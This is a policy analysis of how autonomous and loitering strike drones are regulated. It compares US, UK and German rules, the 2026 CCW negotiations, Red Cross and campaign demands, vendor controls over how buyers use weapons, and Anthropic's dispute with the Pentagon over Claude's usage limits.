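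The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. No new version of the directive appears to have become public by early December, but the Pentagon could have finished one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to the rules. However, a company that starts designing a drone today can't be sure that it will face the same review when the drone is ready.

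Congress may write parts of the old policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would make the existing review process a legal requirement. The bill would also define human judgement more concretely. Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, have a fail-safe that enables manual control, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

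Drones that fly on after losing their link might not meet the Senate's requirements, because nobody can supervise them or take manual control, even if an operator chose the target a moment earlier. If the final law applied these requirements strictly to semi-autonomous weapons too, it could rule out choosing a target before the link is lost, a practice Ukrainian crews rely on. The law would be less restrictive if it accepted a drone that breaks off or destroys itself as fail-safe. The requirement to keep records is easier to defend, because investigators lack those records today.

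A law would also last longer than a directive. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal pointed out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress.

### A command to buy drones faster

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. He set up a team called Project Agincourt to build it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team plans to name a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working by 1 October.

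The command doesn't exist yet, and its powers are uncertain. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create such a command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. It adds that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. But Vincent writes that creating the command itself requires authorisation by law. In case of a refusal, the team's memo suggests that the defence secretary could delegate powers he already has. A rival Senate proposal would create a similar command with more limited purchasing authority. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support in Congress is doubtful.

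Nothing announced so far exempts the command from Directive 3000.09, but the command could still change what counts as proof that a drone is ready. The project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. These are good tests of whether a drone can fly in the rain, but poor tests of whether it attacks the right things, because a hit rate doesn't show how many of the targets were mistaken.

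The number of people who check drones has not grown with the number of drones. The administration asked Congress for $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops such weapons, compared with $225 million in the current year. *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (Army Times, 2026) reports that Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, told a hearing that policy "probably" lags behind. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two thirds, although the Senate bill would give that office more work.

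The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found similar gaps in October. It surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The division that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

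Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Even so, the three officials who didn't know are more worrying than the four whose paperwork didn't match, because an army can't notice that an update has made its software worse, or that an enemy's new camouflage has defeated it, if nobody is monitoring it.

### Britain's "appropriate human oversight"

The UK Ministry of Defence's rules for dependable AI, JSP 936, cover AI across the ministry, not only in weapons. They require each major part of the organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for using AI properly. Their standard for people's role is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional debate, which cites version 1.1 of November 2024. A broader British policy commits Britain to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human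 involvement". The standard in NATO's principles is "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

All these standards depend on the word "appropriate", and someone has to decide what it means for each weapon. The British ministry says human involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand. On that reading, even "release into an area" could be acceptable in the right place. A closely supervised drone could still fail the standard if its operators had too little time to intervene.

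This makes a British story from June 2026 hard to assess. The Financial Times reported that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war, according to a single line in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item mainly about the Pentagon. That line isn't enough to establish a new policy without an official text to confirm it. "Choose targets" could mean that software proposes them to an officer, which armies already allow, or that a drone attacks them without human approval. Version 1.1 of JSP 936 can't be used to tell which of these ministers were considering, because it predates the report by more than a year.

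### Germany tests before it buys in bulk

Germany's purchase of the HX-2 and Stark's Virtus shows how a parliament can use its control of spending to make an army finish its tests. The Bundestag lets the government order large numbers of a drone only after it has passed qualification, the formal process of proving that a weapon meets its requirements. A parliamentary vote on 25 February 2026 preceded the trials. Firm orders so far cover only the munitions needed for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), which relies partly on reporting by hartpunkt. A third drone, Rheinmetall's FV-014, will go through qualification later because Germany bought it later.

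The Virtus and HX-2 drones have both flown against hard targets with live warheads. hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) dates the Virtus trial to the end of August and the HX-2 trial to mid-November. Höller places both in the week of 9 November. hartpunkt's dates are probably right, since it distinguishes between the two campaigns and Großwald traces its information to the procurement office.

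The trials tested whether the drones reliably hit designated targets and whether the warheads worked on impact. The drones did not have to find the right target first. According to Höller, the procurement office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit. Without the number of shots, a pass is hard to interpret. At 95 per cent confidence, five hits from five shots would be compatible with a true hit rate as low as 55 per cent, whereas thirty hits from thirty shots would put the rate above 90 per cent.

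Neither drone had completed qualification by 20 November, but the procurement office expected initial deliveries and troop training before the end of the year. The Bundestag's condition may allow this as long as these drones don't come from a series order. The army plans to start equipping its armoured brigade in Lithuania in 2027, which leaves little time to correct any problems that later tests reveal.

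Germany's requirements on human control are much less clear. Höller describes both drones as weapons that search for targets until a human operator decides whether to authorise a strike, but this is a description of how they work, not a published condition of the contract. Eckert reported that the defence ministry has declined to say which steps of an attack a person must always decide. Germany also has to carry out an Article 36 review of each drone, and a direct hit on a tank at the Meppen test centre doesn't answer the questions in that review.

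The rest of qualification could still cover the operator's part. The German military wants thorough tests of the "interaction of the various system components", which include the operator's screen and the data link. Testers could show operators unstable video of the kind that Ukrainian crews reportedly complained about, with some ambulances and wrecks in it, and count how many attacks the operators wrongly approve. They could also cut the link before confirmation in a few hundred simulated flights and check that the drone never attacks. If members of the Bundestag want these results before they pay for thousands of drones, they should ask for them before qualification ends, because after that their condition no longer blocks the order.

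## What do states and international bodies ask for, and which strike drones would meet it?

Germany and every other buyer of the HX-2 can set their own conditions for it. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade trying to agree on conditions that would apply to all buyers. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict, and existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

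### From eleven principles to a set of elements

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the parties agreed to hold informal meetings. A formal Group of Governmental Experts later took over, and in 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles. These affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. They don't specify what an operator must see or decide, so a brigade could claim to follow them under any of the four arrangements.

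In 2023 the parties gave the experts a more definite task. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, quotes the mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts were to draft the contents of a possible agreement and leave open whether it would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

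The December draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) resembles an outline of a concept of operations. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations. Those who use the weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Limiting the number of engagements would restrain a swarm, because a brigade could no longer treat an afternoon of strikes by twenty drones as one use of force.

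The adopted elements keep much of this. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, summarises them. States should use autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control, and keep a way to stop or disable them where feasible. They should "appropriately" limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of the operation. They should also guard against automation bias, and they can't transfer responsibility to a machine.

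As with the British and American standards, much depends on how "appropriately" is interpreted. The summary of the elements does not specify how large a search area can be before the risk of a false match becomes too high. No single maximum area could suit both a desert and a suburb, but the text could have required commanders to calculate the expected number of false matches and keep it below a limit set beforehand.

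### What disappeared in the last week

The draft that the experts discussed in their final session was stricter. It would have banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would also have required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

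Delegates described the losses at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil regretted that the references to reliability, predictability and traceability had been removed and that the language on prohibitions was weaker. Norway regretted the absence of a rule that people must authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets, and Ireland regretted the absence of legal reviews after a weapon has been modified. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental changes at the last minute. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before the group adopted its report.

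For strike drones with weekly software updates, the most serious loss may be the rule on modified weapons. The United States told the same meeting that the experts had only needed more time to work out when and how to review modifications. If so, the rule could return. For now, armies have no agreed international guidance on when a software update calls for a new review.

Some states interpret parts of the surviving text as requiring less than it appears to. According to a United Nations transcript, the delegate of Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, said before the report was final that his country understood references to control and human judgement as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control over a weapon. He added that the elements don't rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. That reading would allow "release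 into an area" if the limits were tight enough.

### Seven states ask for a treaty

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what to do with the elements. Three days earlier, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties negotiate a binding protocol within a year. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements as they wrote the treaty and not in another round of discussion. The United States had already proposed a non-binding document on a much longer timetable. 日本時事新聞 compares these proposals with another in the conference papers and with the final decision:

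| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

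The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and says some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The final document confirms that the conference adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure and couldn't formally review how the convention is working, but it doesn't name the states responsible.

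The conference endorsed the elements and asked the experts to turn them, by consensus, into an instrument setting out which rules of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how to implement them. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The change probably won't much affect how delegates bargain over the text, but it means that no state has promised to end up with a treaty.

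The instrument's legal force is undecided because the conference left that question to the experts as well. Their 2028 report must recommend, by consensus, whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The United States or Russia could therefore refuse in 2028, as they did in 2026. Even a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, had 111 parties in May 2026.

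The experts will have little time to resolve any of this. They get 10 days a year for two years, or 20 days in total, while the three proposals would have given them 25, 30 and up to 50. They took 30 days to produce the elements, and managed that only by leaving out the points they couldn't agree on. Their next meeting starts on 1 March 2027.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", Anews reports, although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The diplomat's description seems fairer, because the experts now have to write a whole instrument, which is more than they had to do before, but the states that don't want a treaty can take back any concession in 2028.

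### What 163 votes mean

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, so a minority can't block them. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

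Campaigners and the Red Cross cite the 163 votes as a mandate for action. The votes do show widespread impatience with the talks, but a state can vote for negotiations without wanting a binding result. Reuters reported that around 100 countries backed binding rules at the Review Conference. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95, according to Anews.

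Support seems to be growing. At the experts' meeting in September 2025, 42 states delivered a joint statement that Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes as one of the session's highlights. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its members, which would have been enough to start negotiations under a majority rule.

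Supporters of a binding treaty could take the question to the General Assembly or write one among themselves, as other states did for landmines in the 1990s. At the preparatory meeting, Singapore's delegate raised the main objection, that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable autonomous weapons stayed out. The landmine treaty supports both sides of this argument. It made mines disreputable well beyond its members, but Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it because Russia, which never joined, became too threatening.

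### Two bans and a set of limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for a prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict, and another on those that target people. The wording it proposed for the second in August 2026 would bar states from developing or using an autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people.

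Its main reason is that the law protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and the organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that attacks people by itself wouldn't risk killing such soldiers. It also expects these weapons to spread. Police forces might use them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and criminals or armed groups might acquire them. A cheap drone that recognises a person is probably easier for such groups to use than one that must find and destroy a tank.

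The proposed ban would still allow attacks on crewed vehicles such as tanks, because the software targets the vehicle rather than the people inside. This exception follows from the concern about how quickly a person can gain legal protection, though it may seem odd to anyone who objects to machines killing people at all.

The Red Cross would allow all other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Otherwise, it warns, a weapon could strike a civilian bus that had carried troops for a while but had since returned to normal service. Since 2021 it has also called for limits on the duration, area and scale of these weapons' use, for keeping them away from civilians, and for supervision that lets a person step in and switch them off. These limits would rule out "vehicles" as a target class, even on a road that the enemy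 uses every night.

Stop Killer Robots asks for much the same two bans as the Red Cross, except that it wants to prohibit systems that people can't meaningfully control rather than unpredictable ones. A predictable drone could still fail the campaign's test, for example because it reliably attacks before its supervisor has time to look at the target. Stop Killer Robots (2025) also asks states to define autonomous weapons broadly and "to reject the automation of killing". Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people but warns that this wouldn't be enough, since a drone that attacks only vehicles can still kill a family in a car.

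In November, both organisations thought the talks had gone on long enough. At the September meeting, the Red Cross delegate had repeatedly described the experts' old mandate as finished, in the hope that nobody would propose renewing it.

### Governments that see no need for new law

In its November paper, the United States said it preferred a non-binding document because states could apply it at once, without parliamentary ratification, and revise it as technology changes. The paper also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

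The point about flexibility is good, since a treaty written in 2019 might have missed the drones that armies fly today, though an army can ignore a flexible document as quickly as it can adopt one. The argument about need is weaker, because the armies hold the mission settings and logs that could show whether it is true. The United States could help its case by publishing some of them. It has suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, which would be a first step.

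Russia's delegate told the September meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions or restrictions. He accepted that human control is important, but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods. Under that approach, one army could require an operator to approve every strike, another could release its drones over a town, and both could claim to exercise human control. Russia also considers it counterproductive to discuss the subject outside the CCW, where it can block a treaty by objecting alone.

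Israel said the least, with its delegate praising the experts' work, calling the CCW the most appropriate forum, and stressing that the elements leave open the form of any agreement. In earlier rounds Israel has argued, much like the United States, that existing law is adequate and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. Israel developed the Harpy and has more experience with autonomous weapons than most countries.

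China's position is harder to classify. It supports developing rules within the CCW, wants a mandate that everyone can accept, and abstained in the First Committee. In 2022 it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, operates without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to qualify, the ban would cover hardly any real strike drones, because a working abort command would be enough to exclude a drone from the definition.

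### Ukraine and Germany

Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua, which cites the Guardian. Its crews depend on terminal guidance. A protocol that let a drone finish an attack on a target chosen by its pilot would restrict them little, but a stricter one could put them at a serious disadvantage, especially as Russia would probably not join. Ukraine therefore has good reason to help draft the protocol, and its crews know better than most delegates how often a link fails and at what point in the flight.

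Germany has for years supported a two-part approach in which states would ban weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law or that operate wholly outside human control, and regulate the others. Germany wrote a paper with Belgium, France and Singapore on possible next steps within the CCW, but it wasn't one of the seven states that proposed a treaty in November. In September its delegate called the elements "an excellent result", given how far apart the parties had been, and asked for work towards "a meaningful instrument". He didn't say whether the instrument should be binding.

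Germany's caution may reflect a belief that a treaty without the United States and Russia would achieve little. It also keeps more options open for the German government, which hasn't specified which steps of an attack require a human decision. Germany could specify them for its own forces without waiting for an agreement in Geneva.

### Voluntary promises

Outside the CCW, more than fifty states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They promise to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, train operators, and test systems throughout their service life. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A drone without a link to its operator would meet this last condition only if it could disengage on its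 own.

The declaration isn't binding, and nobody checks whether states keep to it. Its advantage is that it applies to military AI in general, not only to weapons. It would therefore cover programs that propose targets to an officer, such as Helsing's Altra, which could fall outside a weapons protocol.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, have also taken a voluntary approach. The first was in The Hague in 2023, the second in Seoul in 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to press reports, the third ended with twenty principles on issues such as human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed them, and neither the United States nor China did. This weakens the argument that non-binding rules can quickly bring in the major powers, because those powers can decline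 a voluntary text too.

### The four arrangements compared

The table applies the three sets of demands to a drone that attacks an enemy tank. All four arrangements must also comply with existing humanitarian law. "Outside the definition" means that a drone used that way wouldn't count as an autonomous weapon under the experts' elements.

| Arrangement | Red Cross position | Experts' elements | Campaign's demand |
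|---|---|---|---|
| Operator confirms | Allowed | Probably outside the definition | Allowed if the operator can really judge the target |
| Target chosen before the link is lost | Probably allowed, if the drone can attack only that tank | Probably outside the definition; doubtful if the drone must find the tank again | Doubtful, and more so the longer the drone flies alone |
| Attack unless stopped | Allowed only within strict limits and with time to intervene | Allowed within "appropriate" limits | Doubtful, because the supervisor may have only seconds |
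| Release into an area | Doubtful over empty ground, not allowed near civilians | Allowed within "appropriate" limits | Probably not allowed |

If the target is a group of soldiers, the Red Cross and the campaign would forbid "attack unless stopped" and "release into an area" outright. "Operator confirms" would remain possible, because a person selects the target and can see whether anyone is surrendering. The experts' elements contain no special rule for attacks on people.

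### A chosen target after the link is lost

A drone that pursues a chosen target without a link is the hardest case in the table, and probably the most important, because armies in Ukraine already use it. Whether it would meet what states and international bodies ask for depends on what the software does between the loss of the link and impact.

The elements' definition of an autonomous weapon excludes attacks in which the people who plan or carry them out determine the specific target and the timing. If an operator confirms a tank as the target, jamming cuts the link, and the drone hits that tank ten seconds later, a person has determined both, so on this reading the drone isn't an autonomous weapon. Most governments would presumably be content with that.

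The case changes if the drone loses sight of the tank and has to find it again. On 4 September the chair, In den Bosch, read out an interpretation of the definition. An attack stays outside the definition if people choose a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category or class, and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the weapon falls within the definition. A drone that looks for marks of the confirmed tank, such as its number or a damaged skirt, is still pursuing that tank, but one that looks for "a tank" is choosing from a class, even if its operator had one tank in mind.

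How much this matters depends on how long the drone has been without a link. The tank could have driven off in any direction, so the area that the drone has to search grows with the square of the time. If other tanks are spread evenly over the battlefield, the expected number of them in that area is

tanks per km² × π × (speed × time)².

Suppose that there is one other tank for every two square kilometres and that the confirmed tank can drive at 20 km/h. After ten seconds it could be 56 metres away, and the expected number of other tanks within that distance is about 0.005, so a tank the drone finds there is almost certainly the right one. After five minutes it could be 1.7 kilometres away, and the expected number of other tanks is about 4.4, so a tank the drone finds within that distance is more likely to be another one, even though the drone's software is the same.

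If a drone hits a different enemy tank from the one its operator confirmed, nobody has judged the surroundings of that tank, which may be standing beside a clinic. The strike may still be lawful, and a commander might not mind, but the Red Cross would have reason to object because the sensors rather than the user would have determined what the drone struck. A sensible rule would let the drone continue only while it keeps the confirmed object in view, and make it abort the attack if it loses sight of the object for more than a second or two. This would prevent some successful attacks in smoke or woodland, but the operator would still decide what the drone strikes.

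The campaign's objection would go further, because even with a perfect lock, nobody can call off the attack if a bus arrives. In 2019 the group Article 36 raised concerns about attacks whose planners don't stipulate "specific times and places" for the use of force. A drone that dives at a visible tank for ten seconds meets that standard about as well as an artillery shell does, but one that pursues its target across several villages for five minutes doesn't.

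The same test helps with Tan's scattered tanks. The brigade had identified a particular formation, the same example of a specific group that in den Bosch gave. The swarm would fall outside the definition if its software could tell that formation's tanks from all others in the area. If the software can recognise only tanks in general, the brigade has in practice given the swarm a class of target rather than a specific group. The United States and the Red Cross could both accept this answer even if they disagreed about what to call the drone.

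### Why other cells are uncertain

"Operator confirms" drones may sometimes fall within the elements' definition, because in den Bosch said that what counts is what a system "is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. A drone with a locked mode for attacking without confirmation arguably has that capability. Under US policy, the test is instead whether a drone has a mode in which it is "intended" to work autonomously. But the elements' definition excludes attacks in which people set the target and the time, so a state could also argue that such a drone falls outside it. This matters little for now, because weapons within the definition aren't banned. Their users only have to apply the limits in the elements, and an army whose operators confirm every target should have little trouble doing so.

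Stop Killer Robots' approval of "operator confirms" is conditional for a different reason, which is how much time the operator has. An operator with six seconds for each of twenty drones technically confirms every strike, but the campaign would be unlikely to call that meaningful. The Red Cross has the same worry about supervision under "attack unless stopped". A one-kilometre dive lasts roughly 16 seconds, which could be enough time to supervise one drone over open ground. If the link is likely to fail, the brigade should judge its plan by the standards for "release into an area".

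"Release into an area" is doubtful under the Red Cross position even where there are no civilians. A drone that searched empty desert for tanks for five minutes would meet the position's limits on target, time and place, but nobody could intervene or switch it off. The organisation would have to decide whether tight limits can make up for the lack of supervision. They can make up for much of it if patrols have just checked the ground, but they would not protect a tank crew that tried to surrender.

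The elements are more permissive here because they would require a way to stop the weapon only where feasible. Italy's delegate also noted that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". An army can therefore argue that its commander exercised control by drawing the boundary and setting the timer. That argument is reasonable for a small, empty area, but the same wording would also cover a large, busy one unless the next instrument defines more fully what makes a limit appropriate.

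### How known drones would fare

No one can certify a drone model on this basis, because most of the models can fly in more than one arrangement. But published accounts allow some provisional answers about particular uses.

The HX-2 would meet all three sets of demands if it follows Simon Brünjes's rule and aborts the attack whenever it loses contact. If it instead completes its dive after the link fails, as Calibre Defence's account suggests, it belongs in the second row, and the answer depends on whether it can switch to another vehicle. Helsing could settle the question by publishing how the drone behaves when it loses its lock. The Switchblade 300, as its maker advertises it, waits for an operator and can break off when a civilian appears, so it should meet all three sets of demands as long as its operators have enough time.

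A Kargu-2 that hunted retreating soldiers without a data link, as the UN Panel's wording suggests, would violate both bans on targeting people. It wouldn't clearly violate the experts' elements, which would require its users to show that their limits on area and time were appropriate. In this respect, the elements fall short of what the Red Cross wants. The Russian V2U would also violate both bans, but not clearly the elements, if its crews let it pick out infantry, though nobody outside Russia knows what targets they allow.

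The Harpy is a more awkward case for campaigners. It is autonomous by any of these definitions, but its targets, military air-defence radars, are military objectives by nature and tend to stand away from houses. If its flight is short and its search area well chosen, it might come closer to meeting the Red Cross's limits than a drone whose operator hurriedly approves every vehicle on a crowded road as a target.

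## Can a company's review bind the user, and who answers for an unlawful strike?

A manufacturer can review how it expects an army to use a drone, but the army decides how to use it and can change its mind after delivery. Wood and colleagues note that a system alone rarely shows whether its use is permissible, because the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more. Although the company designs the system, it can only influence the context in which the army uses it.

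### How one setting can undo a review

Suppose a company's reviewers approve a drone for use in "operator confirms" mode. When the drone finds a match, it sends the operator a picture, waits up to 60 seconds for an answer, and breaks off the attack if none comes. Three months later, jamming is stopping too many of the brigade's attacks, so an officer changes one entry in the settings menu to make the drone attack if no answer comes.

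While the link works, this arrangement is "attack unless stopped". When the enemy jams the link, it becomes "release into an area", even though the aircraft, the recognition software and the company's ethics report have not changed.

An example with invented numbers shows why a brigade might do this. Suppose 100 drones each find an object, and 10 of the objects are wrong targets. The link is down in 40 cases, equally often for right and wrong targets. Where the link works, operators answer in time and reject 3 in 10 wrong targets but no right ones.

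| What the drone does without an answer | Right targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks off | 54 | 4.2 |
| Attacks | 90 | 8.2 |

The brigade gains 36 attacks on right targets and nearly doubles its attacks on wrong ones. Nobody has looked at any of the 40 additional targets. Nobody asked the company's reviewers, who might have accepted this in an empty valley.

A software update can have the same effect without anyone changing the menu setting. For example, the new version might treat the launch order as confirmation of any object that closely resembles the reported tank. The menu would still read "confirmation required", so an operator would have no reason to suspect a change. If engineers then lowered the required resemblance so that the drone worked better in snow, almost any tank would count as confirmed.

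The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse" (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The Act exempts military systems, but a drone maker could make the same assessment voluntarily. For this drone, foreseeable misuse would include switching off the confirmation to get round jamming.

### Contracts, locks and keys

A contract can list forbidden uses, but the supplier can't act on a breach until it discovers one. If an army stores its mission logs on a classified network, the supplier may never learn of a breach. If it does, it can end the contract or claim damages, but neither disables the drones already delivered. A stronger contract would let an inspector in the defence ministry check a sample of mission settings every month and report breaches to the supplier. The buyer would have to agree to this, and the inspector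 would still work for the buyer.

Leaving a function out of the software restricts a user more reliably than a promise not to use it, because a crew can't select a mode that doesn't exist. But an army with good programmers and access to the software could add the mode itself, or fit a flight computer from another supplier.

A company can also build the function and lock it, so that the drone accepts a new attack mode only from a file with the maker's digital signature. The lock depends on who controls the signing key. A thief or a disloyal employee could misuse the key, a government could order the company to hand it over, or the company could decide to use it itself. Simon Brünjes of Helsing left that last possibility open when he called a full-scale war "a different question".

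Buyers have good reason to want control of the software themselves. On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse the battlefield and identify targets. The defence minister said that Poland would hold "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* objects that keeping the servers in Poland doesn't settle who writes and updates the software. A state with full control wouldn't have to fear that a foreign company might switch off its weapons during a war, but the company could no longer hold that state to limits on their use.

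The company and the army could share control by requiring signatures from both for a new attack mode. Few governments would accept this if the company's refusal, or the destruction of its office, could block the army in an emergency. They might accept an override that the army could use alone but that left a permanent record for parliamentary inspectors.

### Updates, training and refusal to sell

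A maker that controls software updates has continuing influence over users, especially where crews want frequent new versions. It could withhold updates from a unit that broke the agreed limits. But older software may be worse at telling tanks from tractors, so withholding updates could harm civilians. The threat is also weak if the current version works well enough, or if the contract obliges the maker to keep updating.

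Training helps prevent honest mistakes. An instructor can explain that "attack if no answer comes" takes the decision away from the operator whenever the enemy jams the link, which isn't obvious from a menu. Training won't stop an officer who understands this and wants the extra hits. Armies also soon train their own instructors, who may teach shortcuts as well as the official procedures.

Refusing to sell works only before delivery. It can fail if a rival makes the sale or an approved customer passes the drones on.

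The state can prosecute a company that ignores an export licence, which is an advantage over all these private means. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, parties must refuse an export if they know the buyer would use the weapons to attack civilians, and must assess the risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. But a licence usually approves a product for a country, not a particular attack mode. Germany also needs no export licence when it buys drones from a German company for its own army.

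A licensing government may also put other interests first. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 licences for exports to Israel because it saw a clear risk of serious violations. It largely exempted parts for the F-35 fighter, which reach Israel through a pool shared by many countries, because it feared disrupting the whole programme. A government could name the permitted attack modes in a drone's licence and require a new licence for any update that adds one. The maker would then have a legal reason to refuse a customer's request for an unlicensed mode, and a legal reason is easier to defend in a negotiation than a moral one.

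### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute over Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, showed what can happen when a supplier insists on limits to how its product is used. Claude isn't drone software, but "lethal autonomous warfare" was one of two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

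US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military users allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

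The Pentagon said that it needed Claude for every lawful purpose and that no supplier could have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, an under secretary, said that Anthropic had suggested officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation would understandably find that unacceptable. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions except through its usage limits.

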